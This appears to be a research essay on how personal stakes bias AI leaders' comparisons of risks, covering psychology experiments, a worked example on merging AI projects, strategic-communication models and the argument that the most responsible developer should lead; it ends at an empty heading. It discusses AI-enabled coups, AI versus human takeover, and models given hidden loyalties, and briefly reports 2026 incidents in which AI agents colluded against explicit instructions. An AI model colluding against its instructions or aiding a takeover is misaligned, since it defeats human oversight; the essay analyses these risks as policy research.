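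Private valuations did not differ significantly between agents who got a flat fee, agents who got a share of their client's gains and agents who hoped the client would reward them with more business. Whether agents had chatted with their client or never met them also made no significant difference. But there were only about nine agents for each combination of role and condition, so the experiments would have missed anything but a large effect. They are good evidence that people can lean towards a client without a financial reason, but they do little to show that money has no influence, especially sums as large as a founder's shares can be worth.

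### Research that companies pay for

In medicine, real money is at stake and the people judging the evidence have years of training. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that weren't. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. They were also somewhat more likely to draw conclusions that their results didn't support.

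The sponsored studies did no worse than the others on the usual checklist of methodological flaws, and they did better on one item, keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment. Their more favorable results must therefore come from something the checklist doesn't cover. Without making any mistake in the trial itself, a company can compare its drug with a weak rival or a poorly chosen dose, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

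AI developers have similar freedom when they test their own models, because they choose which dangers to test for and which results to publish. A company could accurately test whether its model helps novices make a pathogen, but never test whether its own executives could give the model a hidden loyalty. Even if every published result were correct, together they would still make misuse look like the better-documented danger.

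Writing a review article, which sums up a whole field, is a task closer to ranking risks. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Industry ties were the only factor that predicted the conclusion after Barnes and Bero controlled for article quality, peer review, topic and year.

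The contrast is far larger than any found in the laboratory, but it doesn't measure self-serving bias alone. Tobacco companies could choose scientists who already doubted the danger (selection), and paid authors could write what they didn't believe (strategic misstatement). A drug company can likewise knowingly withhold a trial result. Laboratory experiments can separate these explanations by random assignment, but their stakes are small, and studies of real industries with large stakes can't separate them. The tobacco figures therefore can't be used directly to estimate self-serving bias among AI developers.

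### Whether power itself distorts judgment

The biased parties described so far were opponents, agents or contractors. Leaders of AI projects also have authority over other people, and some psychologists think authority changes how people reason, regardless of what they want to be true.

In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky, Magee and colleagues asked 57 students to write about a time when either they had power over somebody or somebody had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Among those who had recalled having power, 33% drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% of those who had recalled being in someone's power. The psychologists took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing other points of view. But the sample was so small that the difference comes down to a few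 students, and without a neutral group, the result could equally mean that remembering powerlessness makes people more attentive to other people's perspectives.

Leaders who overestimate their own control might be more dangerous than leaders who ignore other people's views, because they would trust safeguards that depend on themselves. In *Illusory Control*, Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues (2009) asked about 40 students to write recollections, some of them about having power. They then offered the students money for correctly predicting the roll of a die, and let them choose whether to roll it themselves or have the experimenter do it. Everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll, compared with fewer than 70% in each of the other groups. This isn't a clear error, since rolling the die yourself doesn't lower your chance of winning and may just be more fun. But in other experiments in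 the paper, people who felt powerful reported more control over events beyond their reach.

*Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* (Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2012) used a better measure, because participants could lose money by betting on their own knowledge. Across five experiments, people with more power were more overconfident and lost more money. Three experiments again used recollections, but one measured the power people had in their jobs and another assigned them to powerful or subordinate roles. The overconfidence disappeared when the experimenters made powerful people feel incompetent in the area they controlled. If that holds outside the laboratory, the founders most at risk of overconfidence would be those with a record of being right about AI, because they have the least reason to feel incompetent.

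Attempts to replicate this kind of work have largely failed. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated one of the 2006 experiments on power and perspective-taking with thousands of participants, including students at 20 universities and an online sample, and found essentially no effect. A related experiment with 42 people had suggested that standing in an expansive pose makes people feel powerful, changes their hormones and leads them to take more risks. *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing* (Ranehill et al., 2015) repeated it with 200 people, who reported feeling more powerful but showed no change in hormones or risk-taking. Dana Carney, who led the original experiment, later said she no longer believed in the effect.

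These failures mostly involve brief exercises meant to make students feel powerful. Spending ten years running a company whose employees depend on one's goodwill may change a person a great deal, even if spending five minutes writing about a summer job as a supervisor does not. Still, the claim that power corrupts the judgment of AI leaders needs evidence other than these experiments. The evidence that taking a side distorts judgment is considerably stronger.

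### Why interested parties trust their own judgment

People who know about these biases tend to think they escape them. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) named this tendency in *The Bias Blind Spot*. They described several biases to Stanford students, including the habit of taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. The students thought each bias affected them less than it affected the average American. They might have been right about that, but they also thought they were less biased than their own classmates, which can't be true of a whole class. Airport travellers thought the same about their fellow travellers.

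In another of their experiments, students who had rated themselves above average on various traits read that most people overrate themselves in this way. They could then revise their opinion of how accurate their ratings had been. Some admitted they had probably been too generous, but 63% said the ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

Litigants behave much the same way. Babcock and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which they told people about the self-serving bias before they bargained. The warning reduced neither the bias nor the number of failed negotiations. The participants expected their opponents to show the bias but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

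Moore and colleagues' agents were a little more self-aware. On average they admitted that their role had affected their private valuations, but badly underestimated how much. In the first of the two experiments, the sellers' agents thought the role had added $0.89 million, but their valuations were $2.9 million above the professors'. The buyers' agents thought it had taken off $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below. In the second experiment, 57% bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% were right.

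An AI executive who concedes in an interview that "of course we might be biased" may therefore be sincere and still adjust for only a fraction of the bias. The blind spot also suggests that such executives would find it easy to believe that a rival's caution about sharing power was really ambition, and hard to believe the same of themselves. This may be true even if they are all honest and have read the psychology.

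### How far the findings carry over to heads of companies and states

None of these experiments included the head of a frontier developer or of a government, or had subjects compare the risks of AI. Autor's notes list three general doubts about the bargaining experiments: the subjects were inexperienced, the stakes were low, and people may have behaved as they thought the experimenter wanted.

Experience seems to reduce the bias in some jobs and not in others. Babcock and colleagues argue that it would cure a litigant only if it revealed the bias and if knowing about the bias then reduced it. A litigant would have to go to trial many times, lose more than expected, and blame their own forecasts rather than unfair judges. Insurers perhaps come closest, since they see how so many claims end. People who decide how to guard against an AI-enabled coup have no such series of outcomes to learn from.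 If no coup happens, they won't know whether the danger was small or the precautions worked, and if one does, they may not get a second attempt. A leader with thirty years in business or politics could therefore be as inexperienced on this question as a law student.

It is harder to say what larger stakes would do. The experiments with different forms of pay did not find that bias grew with the stakes, but they were too small to rule that out. It still seems natural that a real fortune and a place in history would sway a founder far more than an imaginary client sways an auditor. Large stakes can also make people more careful. A chief executive who misjudges misalignment might die along with everyone else, which is a stronger incentive for accuracy than any experiment can offer. That incentive is much weaker for the risk of concentrated power, because the executive might benefit from the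 concentration.

The students were also playing a game in which they were supposed to take sides, as a plaintiff's lawyer does. A head of state deciding how to control military AI is supposed to want what is good for the country, so the bias could be weaker outside the laboratory. But leaders also spend much of their time as advocates, raising money, testifying to legislatures and reassuring staff. Spamann's students became biased in under an hour, and leaders have usually been arguing one side in public for years before they weigh the risks privately.

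Leaders also have advisers, boards and opponents who can contradict them, which the students mostly lacked. How much this helps depends on whether those people share the leader's stake in the outcome. A chief executive whose employees own shares in the company may hear many careful opinions that are all biased in the same direction.

Finally, the strength of the bias varies from person to person. In an experiment with 468 students at twelve American law schools, Stark and Milyavsky measured how strongly each student preferred a clear answer to an ambiguous one. Those with a strong preference leaned further towards the side they had drawn, both in predicting the judge's award and in judging what was fair. An average gap between two groups therefore can't establish that a particular executive is biased, or how much to discount what that executive says. It does give grounds for thinking that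 a stake of this kind tends to distort judgments of this kind, which is part of what a fair accusation needs. Those grounds are fairly good for someone who has argued a side and then has to judge the same question, but still thin for the separate claim that holding power makes people worse judges.

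## How a personal stake changes a comparison of risks

Most of the distortions in the experiments were moderate. A moderate distortion does little harm when one option is clearly better, but it can decide a close call, and some of the most important choices between AI risks are close.

### One AI project or several

Suppose an adviser has to recommend whether a country should merge its frontier AI projects into one. The numbers here are invented. With several projects, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe from misalignment or misuse and a 4% chance of entrenched autocracy, the extreme form of power concentration. A merger would cut the chance of catastrophe to 7% and raise the chance of autocracy to 10%. For simplicity, assume the two disasters are equally bad and can't both happen.

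An adviser with nothing to gain rejects the merger. The merger lowers one risk by 3 percentage points but raises the other by 6, so the total chance of disaster rises from 14% to 17%.

Now suppose the adviser expects to help run the merged project. They think that if autocracy came, there would be a one-in-two chance that they and their colleagues would be the ones ruling, which they feel would be no great loss. They therefore count the danger of autocracy at half its value. They also judge the safety gain from merging to be 4 points instead of 3, perhaps because they know how careful their own team is. The table shows the weighted total of the two dangers, in percentage points, for each way of judging.

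| How the adviser judges | Several projects | One project | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 10 + 4 = 14 | 7 + 10 = 17 | Several |
| Safety gain of 4 points | 10 + 4 = 14 | 6 + 10 = 16 | Several |
| Autocracy at half weight | 10 + 2 = 12 | 7 + 5 = 12 | Tie |
| Both | 10 + 2 = 12 | 6 + 5 = 11 | One |

Neither error reverses the recommendation by itself, but together they do. Nobody could show that a gain of 4 points was wrong, and the adviser hasn't said anything they think is false.

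The estimate that "half the time it would be us" may be accurate. The adviser's stake affects the comparison when they treat their own rule as harmless, even though everyone outside the project would still lose the ability to remove them. Some people openly defend discounting the risk this way, on the ground that the most responsible developer would do the least harm, but this adviser does it on feeling and has never had to argue for it.

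The discount could easily be larger. Suppose each of four projects accounts for 1 of the 4 points of autocracy risk, and the adviser's own side would account for 8 of the 10 points after a merger. An adviser who ignores the cases in which their own side rules will count 3 points of autocracy risk before the merger and 2 after it. The merger would then seem to reduce both dangers, so the adviser wouldn't feel that they had traded anyone's freedom for safety.

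An adviser can also give the risk of an AI-enabled coup about half its proper weight without ever thinking about who would rule. Estimating that risk requires several guesses, such as how likely it is that one project gets far enough ahead, that its leaders then try to seize power, and that everyone else fails to stop them. If the adviser lowers each of those three guesses by a fifth, their product falls to $0.8^3$, or about 51%, of its proper value. Each guess would still look reasonable to a colleague who checked it.

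A preference for the merger doesn't prove bias, however. The disinterested adviser rejected it partly because they counted the two disasters as equally bad. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as autocracy should favour the merger on the original numbers, since removing 3 points of catastrophe risk then outweighs adding 6 points of autocracy risk. That is a respectable opinion if the catastrophe is human extinction. Someone who holds it honestly would judge autocracy just as bad if a rival were going to run the merged project, but someone who played down autocracy because their own side would be in charge would judge it worse.

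The stake can also affect how the adviser sets up the comparison. At any given date, a merged project might have more capable, and therefore more dangerous, AI than several smaller projects would. If the adviser instead compares the two arrangements at the same level of capability, the merged project reaches that level sooner, which leaves less time to prepare. Both comparisons are legitimate, so an adviser can sincerely choose the one that makes the preferred option look safer.

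An adviser may also overlook alternatives to a merger, since someone who expects to lead the merged project has less reason to look for them. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a forum post that deliberately argues only against a single project, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. But common rules might achieve some of the agreement a merger would, without putting anyone in sole charge. Forethought would rather people work on making whichever arrangement comes about a good one.

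### Thresholds and standards of evidence

An organisation can take one risk more seriously than another without anyone comparing the two. Suppose a developer's safety policy requires the company to hold back any model that gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen. The policy sets no threshold for a model that would let the chief executive replace most of the staff whose cooperation the company now needs. When a test result crosses the pathogen threshold, somebody has to act or explain why not, whereas anyone worried that a model makes the staff dispensable must first persuade colleagues that this matters, possibly a week before the planned release.

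The gap may have an innocent explanation. A test for help with a pathogen is easier to write than one for usefulness in a coup, because specialists can say which steps of working with a pathogen a novice gets stuck on. But people who would rather not have a threshold also put less effort into designing one, and can then truthfully say that no good test exists. Government agencies can do the same when they decide which dangers their officials must report on every year.

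Even when leaders set a threshold for acting on each of two risks, they may demand stronger evidence for one. A precaution that would eliminate a danger and costs 1% as much as the disaster would is worth taking whenever the chance of the disaster exceeds 1%. A leader might apply this rule to misalignment but refuse to act on autocracy until somebody shows that its chance exceeds 5%, because "we can't restructure the company over speculation". The leader would then do nothing about a 4% chance of autocracy. Both of the leader's probabilities could be correct, so checking only the forecasts would not reveal the double standard.

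Different standards for two risks can be fair if the precaution against one is more burdensome or does less good than the precaution against the other. The leader should then be able to say what the extra burden is, without counting their own loss of control, at least when they are supposed to be judging on everyone's behalf.

### Why the direction of bias follows the remedy

People often learn about a risk and a proposed remedy together, and the remedy can affect whether they believe in the risk. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this with Americans' political beliefs. In one experiment, which Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) summarises, participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then considered a policy to address the warming. When the policy emphasised a carbon tax or other regulation,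 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise by at least that much. When it emphasised the free market, for example through new green technology, 55% did. The choice of policy made no difference to Democrats' belief.

Supporters of gun control reacted similarly to a remedy they disliked. They were more likely to play down how often violent break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws than when it was tighter ones.

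People play up a risk when the expected remedy gives them more control and play it down when the remedy limits them. AI leaders are likely to do the same when they judge AI risks. A developer's leaders would probably find evidence of misalignment alarming if the proposed remedy were to let only the most careful company, which they believe is theirs, train the most capable models. They would probably find the same evidence less convincing if the remedy were an outside body with the power to halt their training. Similarly, a defence ministry would probably take foreign misuse of AI more seriously if the remedy were a larger secret programme than if it were a treaty that sends inspectors into its own laboratories.

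People and organizations with a stake in the outcome probably underrate the danger of concentrated power mainly when the remedy would burden them. A company that wants a court to break up a larger rival has reason to emphasize the danger, but it may lose interest once somebody proposes a limit on its own size.

This makes it easier to test an accusation of bias. Critics who say beforehand which remedy a developer expects have to predict either alarm or reassurance, so they can be wrong. Researchers could give executives or officials the same evidence about misalignment and vary at random whether the accompanying proposal would strengthen or limit their organisation. If estimates of the danger did not differ between the two versions, that would count against the rule. Real debates usually involve several remedies at once, and a speech about misalignment could lead to a licence that keeps competitors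 out or to a moratorium that stops everyone. Without evidence of what the speaker expected, critics can easily choose the remedy that fits their accusation.

The psychological evidence for the rule is suggestive but not strong. The three experiments in Duke University's summary had between 120 and 188 participants each, and later work makes the 33-point gap among Republicans look too large. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which Campbell and Kay co-authored, tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little between the parties. That result concerns short messages in general and doesn't refute the 2014 paper, but it gives reason to expect small effects, at least among people with no personal stake beyond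 their politics.

Some of the gap may also have been reasonable. A Republican who reads a forecast next to a proposal for a carbon tax might infer that the forecast came from a political opponent and trust it less. Whether a remedy exists can also affect how much attention a risk deserves. If nobody has a workable way to prevent a certain kind of coup, a government might sensibly spend its money on something it can prevent. But the lack of a remedy shouldn't change its estimate of how likely the coup is.

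### When a listener can correct for bias

Legislators, journalists and voters have to decide how far to believe people with such a stake. They can often protect themselves by asking for the separate estimates instead of the overall verdict. Suppose the adviser tells a minister that the projects should merge. That verdict combines estimates of how much the merger would change each risk, which the adviser may know a lot about, with a judgment of how much autocracy matters, on which the adviser has no special authority. If the minister asks only for the estimates and gives autocracy its full weight, the exaggerated safety gain does no harm. The adviser claims a gain of 4 points, but the gain would have to exceed the 6 points that the merger adds to the risk of autocracy. The minister would still reject the merger if the adviser had also understated that added risk as 5 points.

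When the decision is closer, the size of the bias matters. If the minister knows that this adviser sincerely overstates safety gains by 1 point every time, the minister can correct an estimate of 4 points to 3 and loses nothing by listening to a biased source. But if the overstatement could be anything from 0 to 3 points, the true gain could be anything from 1 to 4. Asking the adviser how biased they are won't narrow that range much, because people tend to badly underestimate their own bias.

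Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, show mathematically why an uncertain slant does more damage than a large one. In their model, a speaker starts with a prior expectation $\mu$ about some quantity, which may differ from everyone else's. The speaker then receives private evidence $x$ about it, with precision $\pi$ (the higher the precision, the smaller the random error). Their opinion is a weighted average of the two:

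$$y = \frac{\mu + \pi x}{1 + \pi}.$$

The listener hears only the opinion $y$ and tries to work back to the evidence. If $v$ is the precision of the listener's knowledge of $\mu$, the error that remains has variance

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\pi} + \frac{1}{\pi^2 v}.$$

The first term comes from flaws in the speaker's evidence and the second from the listener's uncertainty about the speaker's slant. The size of the slant doesn't appear in either term, because a listener who knows it can subtract it, however large. In Sethi and Yildiz's example, an election pollster whose house bias is well known may be more informative than one with a larger sample and an unknown bias.

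The formula also implies that the same slant does more harm where evidence is scarce. Suppose the listener's uncertainty about an executive's slant has a variance of 4, so that $v$ is one quarter. On misuse, the executive has many test results, with a precision of 4, and the total variance is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. On the danger of concentrated power, the executive has much less evidence, with a precision of 1, and the total variance is $1 + 4 = 5$, of which the slant contributes 4. If an outsider had half as much evidence on that question, but the listener knew the outsider's slant exactly, the variance would be only 2. So a government could reasonably rely on a company's leaders for advice about pathogens but prefer a less well-informed historian or political scientist for advice about coups.

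The calculation is the same whether the slant comes from self-interest or from the views that led the executive to join the company. The model assumes that the speaker weighs the evidence correctly. A speaker who also reads the evidence in a self-serving way adds an error that the formula leaves out, and the listener will be even less certain.

Listeners can learn a speaker's slant by hearing their opinions repeatedly. In Sethi and Yildiz's model, they learn more from each opinion if they are well informed themselves, which is an argument for regulators to run some of their own tests even when the developer's are better. But Sethi and Yildiz also show that listeners may keep going back to a few experts whose slant they already understand and never get to know anyone else's. A minister who has dealt with the same three chief executives for years may know how to interpret what they say but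 still miss better information from people the minister has never called.

### What a strategic speaker can still convey

Subtracting a known bias from someone's estimate works if they sincerely report what they think, but someone who chooses their words to get a particular response can anticipate the subtraction. Suppose a developer knows how dangerous a technology is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a regulator decides how strictly to restrict it on the same scale. The regulator wants strictness to equal the true danger, but the developer wants it to be 0.05 higher because strict rules also hold back competitors. If the true danger were 0.50 and the regulator took the developer's figure at face value, the developer would say 0.55. If the regulator expected this and subtracted 0.05, the developer would say 0.60. A larger correction would lead to a larger exaggeration, so no exact figure could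 remain believable.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a speaker can communicate when they can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it. In that situation, the developer can credibly reveal only which of several intervals the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected some mistakes in the proof, but the theorem stands.

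The exact intervals are easiest to calculate if every level of danger is equally likely beforehand and each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wants. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out this case. Call the developer's bias $b$ and suppose there are $N$ messages. After hearing a message, the regulator chooses the midpoint of its interval. A developer exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two responses, or it would exaggerate. What that developer wants is the true danger plus $b$, and this must lie halfway between the two midpoints. The condition holds only if each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. Since the intervals have to add up to 1, the shortest has length

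$$\ell_1 = \frac{1 - 2N(N-1)b}{N}.$$

This length must be positive, so $N$ messages are possible only if

$$2N(N-1)b < 1.$$

With $b = 0.05$, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the developer can send at most three. The lowest interval has length $0.4/3$, or about 0.13, and each of the next two is 0.2 longer than the one before it. The cutoffs are therefore near 0.13 and 0.47.

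| Message | True danger | Regulator's response | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The highest warning covers more than half the scale, so the regulator will respond with a strictness of 0.73 whether the true danger is 0.50 or 0.98. The warning has to be this vague to be believable. A developer who knows that the danger is 0.45 would like a strictness of 0.50, but the medium warning gets it only 0.30. It still doesn't send the highest warning, because 0.73 is further from 0.50 than 0.30 is. If the highest warning covered a narrower range just above 0.47, the response would be closer to 0.50 and the developer would exaggerate.

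A precise-sounding number wouldn't help. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) describes a version of the game in which the speaker tells a "half-truth", a random value from within the correct interval. If a developer announced a danger of 0.81, a regulator who understood the game would learn only that the danger was above 0.47.

If the remedy would restrict the developer, the developer wants a less strict remedy than the regulator does, and the pattern reverses. The cutoffs then lie near 0.53 and 0.87, and "low danger" covers everything from 0 to 0.53. A company's reassurances are therefore its vaguest statements when it expects the remedy to limit it, while its warnings are comparatively precise. When the remedy would help the company, its warnings are the vaguest.

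The regulator can still benefit from listening. In this example, the three messages remove about four-fifths of its expected squared error. That is the best case, because the same game allows outcomes with only two messages or with none that the regulator believes. The maximum number of messages falls as the bias grows. Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculate a maximum of seven for a bias of 0.01 and two for a bias of 0.12. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the regulator can learn nothing.

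The bias may grow as AI becomes more powerful. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) analyses a model in which a second unknown quantity affects how much the two sides' wishes differ. The higher they estimate that quantity, the fewer distinct messages are possible. For AI, that quantity might be the value of being the leading developer. Suppose the bias is a tenth of that value, on an invented scale. At a value of 0.5 the developer can send three messages, at 1 it can send two, and at 2.5 nobody should believe anything it says about the danger. Voluntary warnings would then become less informative as the value of leading increased.

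The developer loses from this too. If the regulator could rely on exact and honest figures, the developer's expected loss would be $b^2$, or 0.0025. With the three messages it is about 0.018, because the regulator often responds far too strictly or far too leniently. Even a self-interested developer should therefore be willing to let outsiders verify its test results if it has to decide before it knows them, though it may regret agreeing afterwards.

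Hasani Balyani and colleagues review laboratory experiments in which speakers revealed less as their interests diverged from the listener's, but often more than the theory predicts. They also put eight language models in the speaker's position, and the models usually stated the true value plus their bias. A listener who had seen many such messages alongside the true values could subtract that bias, but nobody has a comparable record of an executive's warnings about coups alongside the actual danger.

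The basic model also assumes that lying has no downside for the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theories assume either this or the opposite extreme, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Developers are usually somewhere in between. An executive may dislike lying, fear an audit, or face a penalty for misleading a legislature, and any of these may deter an exaggeration that would otherwise benefit the executive. When listeners can check statements, they can also learn from silence. If a regulator knows that a company has tested its model for hidden loyalties and the company won't release the result, the regulator can assume that the result was bad. It can infer much less if it doesn't know whether the company ran the test.

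### Statements against interest

People are right to give more weight to a statement that could hurt the speaker. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a voter thinks there is a 20% chance that company A is close to escaping all outside control. A rival company would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it weren't, because the accusation helps the rival either way. An executive at company A would say so only 30% of the time if it were true and 3% if it weren't.

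By Bayes' rule, the voter should multiply the odds that the claim is true by the probability of the statement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rival's accusation is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the odds to 0.375 and the probability to 27%. The executive's admission is ten times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the odds to 2.5 and the probability to 71%. The claim is much stronger evidence when it comes from the executive because executives hardly ever make it falsely.

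If the executive says nothing, the voter learns little, because silence is likely whether the company is escaping control (70%) or not (97%). The voter's estimate of the probability that the company is escaping control falls only from 20% to about 15%.

An admission can carry extra weight even when the speaker has no strategic reason to make it. If the head of a company sincerely concludes that the company's power has become dangerous, the evidence was probably strong enough to convince someone who was looking for reasons to reject it.

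Once audiences reward such admissions, though, speakers can benefit from making them. Suppose the executives of company A notice that confessing to worries about their own power makes them seem trustworthy, and start to do so 20% of the time when there is nothing to confess. If they still confess 30% of the time when the danger is real, a confession is now only 1.5 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not. It should therefore raise the voter's estimate to 27%, the same as the rival's accusation did. A voter who still treats the confession as rare and damaging to the speaker will believe it far too readily.

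That mistake makes the company look more dangerous than it is, which the company may not mind if the confession also brings trust. An executive might say, "Our power worries us too, which is why it must stay with people who worry about it." If everyone believed this, the executive would end up with more control, even though it sounds like a statement against interest. Listeners can test such statements, including those from real companies, by asking what the speaker would lose if people acted on them. An executive who calls the company's power dangerous and backs a law that would let outsiders remove its leaders could lose a great deal, while one who says the same but asks only for patience would not.

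Admitting a small fault can also make a larger claim seem more credible than it should. Suppose an executive tells a parliamentary committee that the company finished last year's safety tests late, then assures the members that no insider could use its models for private ends. The admission is good evidence about the tests. It supports the assurance only to the extent that candid executives make such admissions more often than calculating ones do, and a calculating executive who knows that committees trust people who admit faults will prepare a small admission in advance.

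## The argument that the most responsible developer should lead

An executive who says that dangerous power should stay with people who worry about it is giving the short form of an argument that AI developers have made since at least 2015. In full it has five premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. It matters greatly who leads.
3. We are safer, or mean better, than whoever would lead in our place.
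4. We can't lead without gathering computing power, talent and secrets.
5. The power we gain will stay under outside checks, or we will share it later.

A developer who accepts all five premises seems to have a duty to race. Each premise is reasonable and some may well be true, but the argument fails if any one of them is false. An ambitious person would have wanted the same conclusion anyway, and the argument uses the fear of concentrated power to justify concentrating it.

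### How the argument spread

OpenAI's founders wanted to stop Google's DeepMind from deciding the future alone. In the May 2015 email that called AI almost impossible to stop, Altman also proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that a month later he suggested five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever that wasn't obvious. Musk agreed to all of it. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

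Musk brought China into the argument in July 2017, when he forwarded an article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He thought the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, which was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely. In a reply that OpenAI later published, he wrote that OpenAI would be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a government project, whose date he marked "??".

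In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also said there that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocating for safety would not be enough.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 on much the same reasoning. Anthropic calls its existence a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. At least three frontier developers therefore exist partly because their founders didn't trust an earlier developer to lead.

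The argument also has a national form, in which "we" are the democracies and the likely alternative is China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended a version of it in his essays.

### Will somebody build it anyway?

Several companies in at least two countries have the money and knowledge to keep developing AI, and if one of them stopped, its customers and much of its staff could move to a rival. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who feel trapped by this. They believe that if their company stops, less conscientious people will take its place, and if it continues, they may take part in enormous harm. Many of them are terrified of the systems they are building, so it would be unfair to treat their belief as merely an excuse.

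Each developer's best evidence that powerful AI is inevitable is the behaviour of the other developers, who give the same reason for carrying on. The claim of inevitability is also vague about timing. Even if humanity will eventually build powerful AI, somebody won't necessarily build it next year if one company holds back, and a delay may be valuable if safety researchers can use it.

Stopping also does not have to be permanent. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) proposes that one frontier company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else follows. This would test the premise with limited downside. Irving concedes that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was working, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

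Someone who profits from racing has little reason to look for signs that rivals would stop. Believing that rivals would not stop also makes the race feel like something nobody chose. A developer who held this belief reluctantly would try to make it false, for example by offering a conditional pause or paying for research on how to verify one. Even then, failure to reach an agreement would not prove bad faith, because companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could face antitrust liability, as Benton points out.

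In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that the chief executives fail this standard. He spoke at the UN Security Council in autumn 2026 alongside Altman and Amodei, and Altman said there that "we have a choice in front of us". Bengio replies that the heads of the big companies don't act like leaders who believe they have a choice.

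The same doubts apply to the race with China. A rival government won't stop merely because an American company does, but it might accept a deal that both sides could verify, perhaps one in which each destroys a large share of its AI chips. But if the democracies announce that they plan to use their lead to overpower it, they give it a strong reason to race, and its racing then seems to confirm what they believed.

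### Does it matter who leads?

The most developed recent case for this argument is Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026), which disputes the view that safety-minded companies and employees must "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Alexander's position in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander prefers a global pause, his "Plan A", but thinks it unlikely. "Plan C" covers what to do without one. The companies that take alignment seriously widen their lead as far as they can and agree to pause among themselves when AI is about to become truly dangerous. They then work on safety for as long as the lead lasts, and release the result just before less careful companies catch up. A lead of a year would allow much more testing than a lead of a week. Mowshowitz criticises the post but accepts that a large share of the good outcomes may have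 to come from something like Plan C.

This argument depends on how hard alignment is. If it is so hard that no plausible lead gives enough time to solve it, it makes no difference who leads. As Brockman wrote in a 2018 email, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." If alignment is easy, even a careless company may manage it, so a careful one has little advantage in safety, and the main concern is what the leader does with an obedient and very powerful system. The leader's skill at alignment matters most between these extremes, and a developer that is proud of its alignment research may readily assume that the actual difficulty falls in that range.

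Developers also tend to assume that control by a human, even a flawed one, would be much better than control by an AI. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, questioned this in rough notes titled *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025). He observed that people fall far short of their own moral standards, while chatbots at the time were more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution and everyday life often reward selfishness and cruelty in humans, but developers can try to train AI without those rewards. A person willing to seize the world is also more likely than most to be ruthless or sadistic.

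The same inference counts against the AI, as Davidson recognised. An AI that takes over is one whose training has gone badly wrong, so the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is little evidence of its character. It might have no values that humans would recognise. Even a tyrant usually enjoys some of the things other people enjoy, and might become kinder once nobody posed a threat. Davidson also wrote before the incidents of 2026, in which, by Bengio's account, agents colluded against explicit instructions. Because of those incidents, AI compares less favourably with ordinary people than it did in early 2025.

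Davidson's argument weakens the assumption that a developer can treat its own control as the safe fallback, though it doesn't establish that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. If the two were about equally bad, replacing a 5-percentage-point chance of one with the same chance of the other would gain nothing. A developer's leader is badly placed to compare them, because they are likely to picture themselves or a colleague in control, while Davidson's argument is about the sort of person who would actually seize power.

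### Are we safer than the alternative?

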